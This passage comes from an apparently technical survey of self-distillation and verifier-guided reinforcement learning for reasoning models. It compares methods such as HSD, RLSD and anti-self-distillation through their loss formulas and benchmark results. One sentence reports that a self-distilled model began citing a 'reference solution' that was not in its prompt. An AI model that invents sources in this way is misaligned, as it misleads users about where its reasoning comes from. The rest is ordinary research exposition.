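AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of four points is little more than one problem. Scores also rose on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, but the method made almost no difference on HumanEval+, an easier programming test.

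HSD, too, uses the log-ratio only for credit within a response. Its loss averages the differences between teacher and student over tokens, and it never compares the responses' totals. Using the totals as rewards would introduce a systematic error. When exactly one of the eight responses succeeds, the seven failures get a successful example as context, but the success gets only the answer, because a response can't be its own example. The successful response's total would then be on a different scale from the other seven. This happens in about 31% of groups if each response has a 22% chance of success.

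Averaging each response's reward over all the demonstrations would allow a fair comparison, but it could favor bland responses. If the joint distribution exists and the demonstrations come from it, a response's average reward is at most zero. It equals zero only if the response is equally likely with every demonstration, which may just mean that it is bland enough to fit any of them.

The choice of context matters even within a single response. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) points out that changing the teacher's context can alter the size and direction of an update, and that greater disagreement with the student does not necessarily make the update more useful. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) notes that a correct final answer does not guarantee that the reasoning behind it is sound. Two successful responses may contain contradictory reasoning, so a token could gain credit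 with one as context and lose it with the other.

### Letting a verifier set the direction

A student that never sees the demonstration can at best match the average of the teachers it learns from. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one common form of the loss, this leaves a remainder that training cannot remove, equal to the mutual information between each token and the demonstration. In the paper's experiments with plain self-distillation, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The model also began to cite a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt.

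Their alternative, RLSD, takes the direction of every update from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. If *A* is the ordinary GRPO advantage, token *t* receives

$$\hat A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\!\left(\Big(\frac{P_T}{P_S}\Big)^{\text{sign}(A)},\,0.8,\,1.2\right)\right]$$

where *P* with subscripts *T* and *S* is the token's probability under the teacher and the student. The clip function replaces values below 0.8 with 0.8 and values above 1.2 with 1.2. The bracket is always positive, so the demonstration can't turn a reward into a penalty. In the example above, treat A as a one-token correct answer. The two demonstrations give ratios of 1.2 and 1.8, and after clipping both become 1.2. The difference between the contexts has disappeared, along with any information it carried.

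RLSD averaged 56.2% on five image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for plain self-distillation. The teacher played a small part in this, because λ starts at 0.5, which limits the change in any token's advantage to 10%, and falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. Li and colleagues also found RLSD better than GRPO, but in *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found it worse on all six of their math benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base.

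Kim and colleagues keep the verifier but invert the ratio. When a response is correct, their method gives extra credit to tokens that the teacher considered less likely than the student did, on the theory that these show the student's own successful reasoning. Incorrect responses get the ordinary GRPO update. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the method reached 22.5% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.0% for GRPO and 13.3% for RLSD. With Qwen3-8B, which was already much stronger, its lead over GRPO was only 0.4 points. When they also applied the inverted weights to incorrect responses, training collapsed after about 40 steps.

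Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, found the same reversal useful when they added the token signal to GRPO's advantage. On five math benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% with GRPO alone, 30.6% with the ordinary signal added and 65.7% with a reversed and bounded version. A teacher that already has the solution assigns low probability to words like "Wait" and "Maybe", so the ordinary signal penalizes the student for reconsidering.

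These reversals are the clearest evidence that the log-ratio is not a scale of quality. In mathematics, rewarding tokens with low scores can produce a better model. Rewarding tokens with high scores, as is usual, worked well for SDPO on science questions and programming, so the meaning of a high score also depends on the task.

Adding the two signals raises a problem because they have different scales. Yang and colleagues found that GRPO combined with a self-distillation loss averaged 52.9%, below GRPO alone, and attributed this to the mismatch between a bounded reward and an unbounded loss. Li and colleagues, however, found that a similar combination was their strongest baseline on math. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses a KL term alongside the verifier's reward.

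Other designs limit what the log-ratio can decide:

- *H²SD* (2026) describes a method called SRPO, which sends successful responses to GRPO and failed ones to self-distillation. In Kim and colleagues' tests on math, it did worse than self-distillation alone.
- *VERPO* (2026) lets the teacher propose corrections to individual tokens and accepts them only when they agree with the direction of the verifier's reward.
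- *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) describes RLCSD, which contrasts the teacher's signal under a correct context with its signal under an incorrect one. This suppresses changes in style that any added context would cause. If both contexts move the model equally far from its own distribution, their mean offsets cancel too.
- *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a log-ratio determines the reward only up to a constant that depends on the input. It therefore trains on pairs, each with one response from the teacher and one from the student, so that the constant cancels.
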